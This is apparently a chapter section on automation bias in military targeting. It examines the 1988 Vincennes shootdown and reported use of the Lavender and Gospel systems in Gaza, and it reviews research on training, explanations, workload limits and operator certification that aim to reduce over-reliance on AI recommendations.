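On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's accounts with data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had tracked the aircraft by radar and recorded its radio replies.

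| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Radio reply | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, a military mode, with a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing throughout the flight | Descending towards the ship |

The inquiry thought the operator had probably left the equipment that reads radio replies pointed at Bandar Abbas, where military aircraft also used the airfield, instead of moving it to follow the airliner. The belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain did not show the aircraft's height, so an operator had to read it from a small display and compare several readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

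The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew had been warned about F-14s, and the aircraft did not answer their radio calls. The inquiry concluded that stress, concentration on one task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. In other words, crew members who expected an attack may have read the data as confirming one.

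According to the inquiry, Aegis recorded accurate data that fitted an airliner, but people had to decide what kind of aircraft it was. Some of them misread the data, and the captain relied on what they told him. There is little sign that they saw the correct data and distrusted it. Kahn and colleagues go further than the inquiry supports when they cite the case as algorithm aversion and say that Aegis correctly identified an airliner but the crew rejected its output.

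The Navy conducted the inquiry itself. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had been the senior US military officer in 1988, acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters, contrary to earlier official statements. His admission matters for judging the ship's conduct, but it does not change the recorded data showing that the aircraft was climbing.

Patriot crews in 2003 believed a wrong classification from their system, whereas the Vincennes crew had accurate data but reached a wrong conclusion. Advice to trust the equipment less would have been bad for the Vincennes crew. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes Army and Navy air defence among its case studies and recommends changes to training, design and procedures. A large arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would have been a useful design change for the Vincennes.

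### Target recommendations in Gaza

The best-known claims about over-reliance in a current war concern Israel's use of two systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender used machine learning to mark people as suspected members of armed groups, according to an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call.

Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The military had approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

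If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that they were men would have caught few of these mistakes, since a man can be a civilian. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The 3,700 estimate counts people marked, not people attacked, and nobody has published the sample behind the error rate or explained how the checkers decided who belonged to an armed group.

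The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the military's own rules.

Some facts do not depend on Abraham's sources. The military publicised the Gospel in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. In a talk in February 2023, an officer from its signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown members of an armed group from known ones, and said that people made the final decisions. The talk seems to conflict with the later denial, but it does not prove how the military used Lavender during the war. No public investigation with access to Lavender's records appears to have established its error rate or the usual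 review time.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 report in The Washington Post, think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. But the Post also reported that the military had lowered the amount of human intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction.

If commanders did accept a 10% error rate, an officer who followed the rules would be accepting exactly as much error as the rules allowed, which is not automation bias in the usual sense. To fix the problem, the commanders would have to change the rules, because training the officer to be more sceptical would achieve little.

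### Training and procedures

#### Practice on known failures

Staff should practise with examples of the system failing, including cases where it misses launchers. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the program make mistakes in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could, but they still did not check everything they should have.

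The invented headquarters could train its officers on the cranes, snowy scenes and decoys that its classifier has mistaken for launchers. These examples will not include new enemy tricks, so instructors should also make up failures that the staff have not seen. Otherwise, officers may learn to doubt the classifier only when they recognise a familiar cause of error, such as a crane.

#### Uncertainty and explanations

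A confidence score should help officers decide which outputs to check, but the evidence that it improves their decisions is weak. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing confidence. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, scores helped people rely on the software when it was more likely to be right but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

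Staff may also respond to a reassuring label that tells them nothing useful. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in the experiment, though in real life it would be sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more. A high confidence score could mislead an officer in the same way, so the screen should also show how many test images resembled the current conditions.

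Explanations can increase or reduce over-reliance on AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied people using AI to solve difficult mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), and found that explanations reduced over-reliance if they made the answer easier to check.

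The 2024 analysis found no significant overall effect from explanations. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, but this result is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. Together, the studies support explanations that point to something an officer can verify. An officer can easily compare "The vehicle has four axles and a raised tube, marked here" with the picture, while a fluent paragraph about enemy doctrine may persuade the officer without making the claim any easier to check.

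#### A human judgement first

An officer who records an opinion before seeing the software's answer can't just copy that answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think, with 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These measures reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less.

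People can also become attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, regardless of whether it was right. Asking for a human judgement first may therefore exchange some over-reliance for under-reliance. (The aircraft experiments can't settle the matter, because everyone in them answered first.)

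To check the classifier, a headquarters could have one analyst identify the object from an unmarked image and a different officer compare that answer with the classifier's. If the answers differed, the headquarters would look again. This takes time and can't be done for every image, since the classifier's purpose is to save people from opening them all, so the headquarters could reserve the procedure for proposed strikes.

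#### Fewer cases and practice without the system

Cervical cancer screening provides a precedent for limiting workload. After reports in the 1980s that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers, US regulations were introduced that limit each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours. Over an eight-hour day, that limit allows an average of nearly five minutes per slide.

There seems to be no comparable evidence on how many targets an officer can review safely. A headquarters can find its own limit by mixing cases with known answers into an exercise and increasing the pace until the error rate rises. Suppose the invented headquarters finds that a useful check takes five minutes. Checking its 288 alarms would then take 24 hours of work, or four analysts working six hours each. If only two analysts are available, the commander should have them review fewer alarms properly and record the rest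 as unreviewed.

Cases with known answers are also useful during ordinary work. Airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A headquarters could do the same with old images of cranes and launchers, provided the software removed every test case before it could reach a firing unit.

Finally, staff need regular practice without the software. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed, but a fall of that size within months is worrying.

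Military staff could lose skills in the same way. A unit can check by switching off the classifier for one day a month and counting how many known launchers the staff find. The commander can then learn of any weakness before enemy jamming forces the staff to work without the classifier.

### Qualifying people and units

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published in April 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes five recommendations:

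- Commanders should set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, and be ready to change its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.
- Operators should learn the system's capabilities and limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination for their role.
- Units should recertify regularly and share performance data with analysts and testers.
- Each unit should have a responsible-AI officer to spread knowledge, report incidents to a higher authority and reduce risks.
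- That officer should record both the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

The recommendations extend existing military practice in areas such as flight safety, which makes them easier to adopt. CSET also warns that language models can generate false justifications and make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An examination should therefore test whether operators can find such a model's mistakes, as well as whether they know how it works.

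An examination needs many wrong recommendations to test reliably whether officers reject them. An officer who accepts one in five wrong recommendations has a 33% chance of rejecting them all if the examination contains five (0.8⁵), but only about a 1% chance if it contains 20. The examination also needs plenty of right recommendations, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. Officers should retake it when a new version of the software makes different mistakes.

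The responsible-AI officer will have a difficult job, because reporting that staff approve targets too quickly may mean criticising a commander who ordered them to hurry. CSET's proposal for reports to a higher authority helps, but the officer would also need access to the system's logs and protection if the commander is displeased. Without these, the unit might appoint someone junior who keeps records but has no influence on its work.

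Commanders also need training, because they influence how much pressure staff feel to act quickly. If every exercise rewards the team with the most strikes, officers will learn that opening an image to check a target wastes time. Instructors can include an apparent launcher that is actually a crane, and credit the officer who delays the strike to look again. They should also include a real launcher that escapes when an officer checks for too long, so that the commander sees the consequences of both striking too soon and waiting too long.
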